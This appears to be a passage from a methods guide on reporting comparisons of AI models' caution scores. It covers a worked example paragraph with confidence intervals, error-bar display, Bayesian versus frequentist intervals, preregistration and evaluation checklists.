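> Model A scored 0.4 points higher than model B on a five-point scale of caution (3.9 and 3.5; 95% confidence interval for the gap −0.4 to 1.2). This does not establish which model is more cautious in general, or that they are equally cautious. On 2 November 2026, each model answered 12 statements five times in one wording, with no system prompt and at its provider's default temperature. Neither model refused. We averaged the repeats and compared the models statement by statement. A was more cautious on seven, B on four, and they tied on one. The interval includes noise from the choice of statements, the wording and the repeats. We took the wording variance from a pilot with four wordings, which is too few for a precise estimate. Our best estimate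 of the standard error is 0.41, but it could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.3. If it is 0.41, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.15 points. We chose the wording before the pilot and compared no other models. The appendix contains the exact model versions, the statements, all 120 answers and the pilot's 192.

The paragraph states the limits of the result right after the gap, because many readers will stop there. A newspaper could shorten it to "A gave slightly more cautious answers than B in a small test, but the test was too small to show a general difference." The researcher may add that A scored higher on these 12 statements as worded, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, if the statements appear with the result.

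The pilot was the better study because it spread 96 answers per model over four wordings, which gives a standard error of about 0.31 by the same error budget. The researcher should report the pilot's gap as well.

### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Miller's tables give a standard error for every score and add a 95% interval for the gap. Arawjo objects to drawing standard errors as error bars because people tend to read the bars as nearly certain to contain the true value, when a bar of one standard error on each side has only about a 68% chance of doing so. Arawjo still wants researchers to report standard errors in the text. A report can follow both by giving standard errors in tables, where other researchers can reuse them, and drawing 95% intervals on charts.

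A chart that compares two models should plot the gap between their scores, because separate error bars are a poor guide to it. If the scores are independent and equally precise, one-standard-error bars that just touch correspond to a P value of about 0.16. For 95% intervals that just touch, Arawjo gives a P value of about 0.006. Pairing makes separate bars even harder to interpret. When the correlation between A and B was 0.8, the paired interval excluded zero, but separate 95% bars for the two models would overlap by more than half a point.

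Arawjo also suggests fading the error bar out between the 95% and 99.9% limits, so that viewers don't treat the 95% limit as a sharp cutoff. In experiments in 2014, Correll and Gleicher found that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading plots than from ordinary error bars. Fading the bar doesn't account for noise that the researcher didn't measure.

### Frequentist or Bayesian intervals

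Arawjo considers this distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions and notes that the two kinds of interval usually converge in large datasets. In a study with 12 questions, they can differ because the prior still affects the result.

Many readers want to know how likely it is that A really is the more cautious model, and only a Bayesian analysis gives such a probability. With a flat prior, which favours no gap over any other, and a standard error of 0.41, the probability is about 84%. If earlier comparisons instead suggest a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability falls to about 72% and the estimated gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.14. Both analyses are legitimate, so a Bayesian report should state the prior and show the result under at least one other. It should do the same for the prior on the wording variance.

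### Preregistration and long lists

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It guards against choices that favour a result, such as keeping only the wording that makes A look most cautious.

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard for studies of models than for studies of people. Sixty calls to a model cost very little and leave no public trace, so a researcher can run the study first and register it afterwards. Technical limits can also force a change of plan, as when two providers' interfaces rejected the temperature planned for *Specification Before Generation*. The plan is still useful if the paper reports the change.

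For exploratory work, a second run is usually the better use of time. The researcher explores freely, writes down the one claim that looks interesting, and tests it on new statements in new wordings. While exploring, the researcher can log the prompts tried. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators who refine a protocol should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

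Long checklists can discourage the hobbyists and journalists who run many of these comparisons, and people can fill them in without thinking. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmarks but don't expect every paper to satisfy every item. They recommend including it as an appendix, with an explanation for each item skipped. They based the checklist on their review and did not test whether using it improves papers, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

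Most entries in the one-day column take a minute each, because the researcher already has the information. The full list is worth the extra work when a paper ranks models by name or when someone may choose a model based on the result. The one-day column is enough for a blog post presented as a first look.
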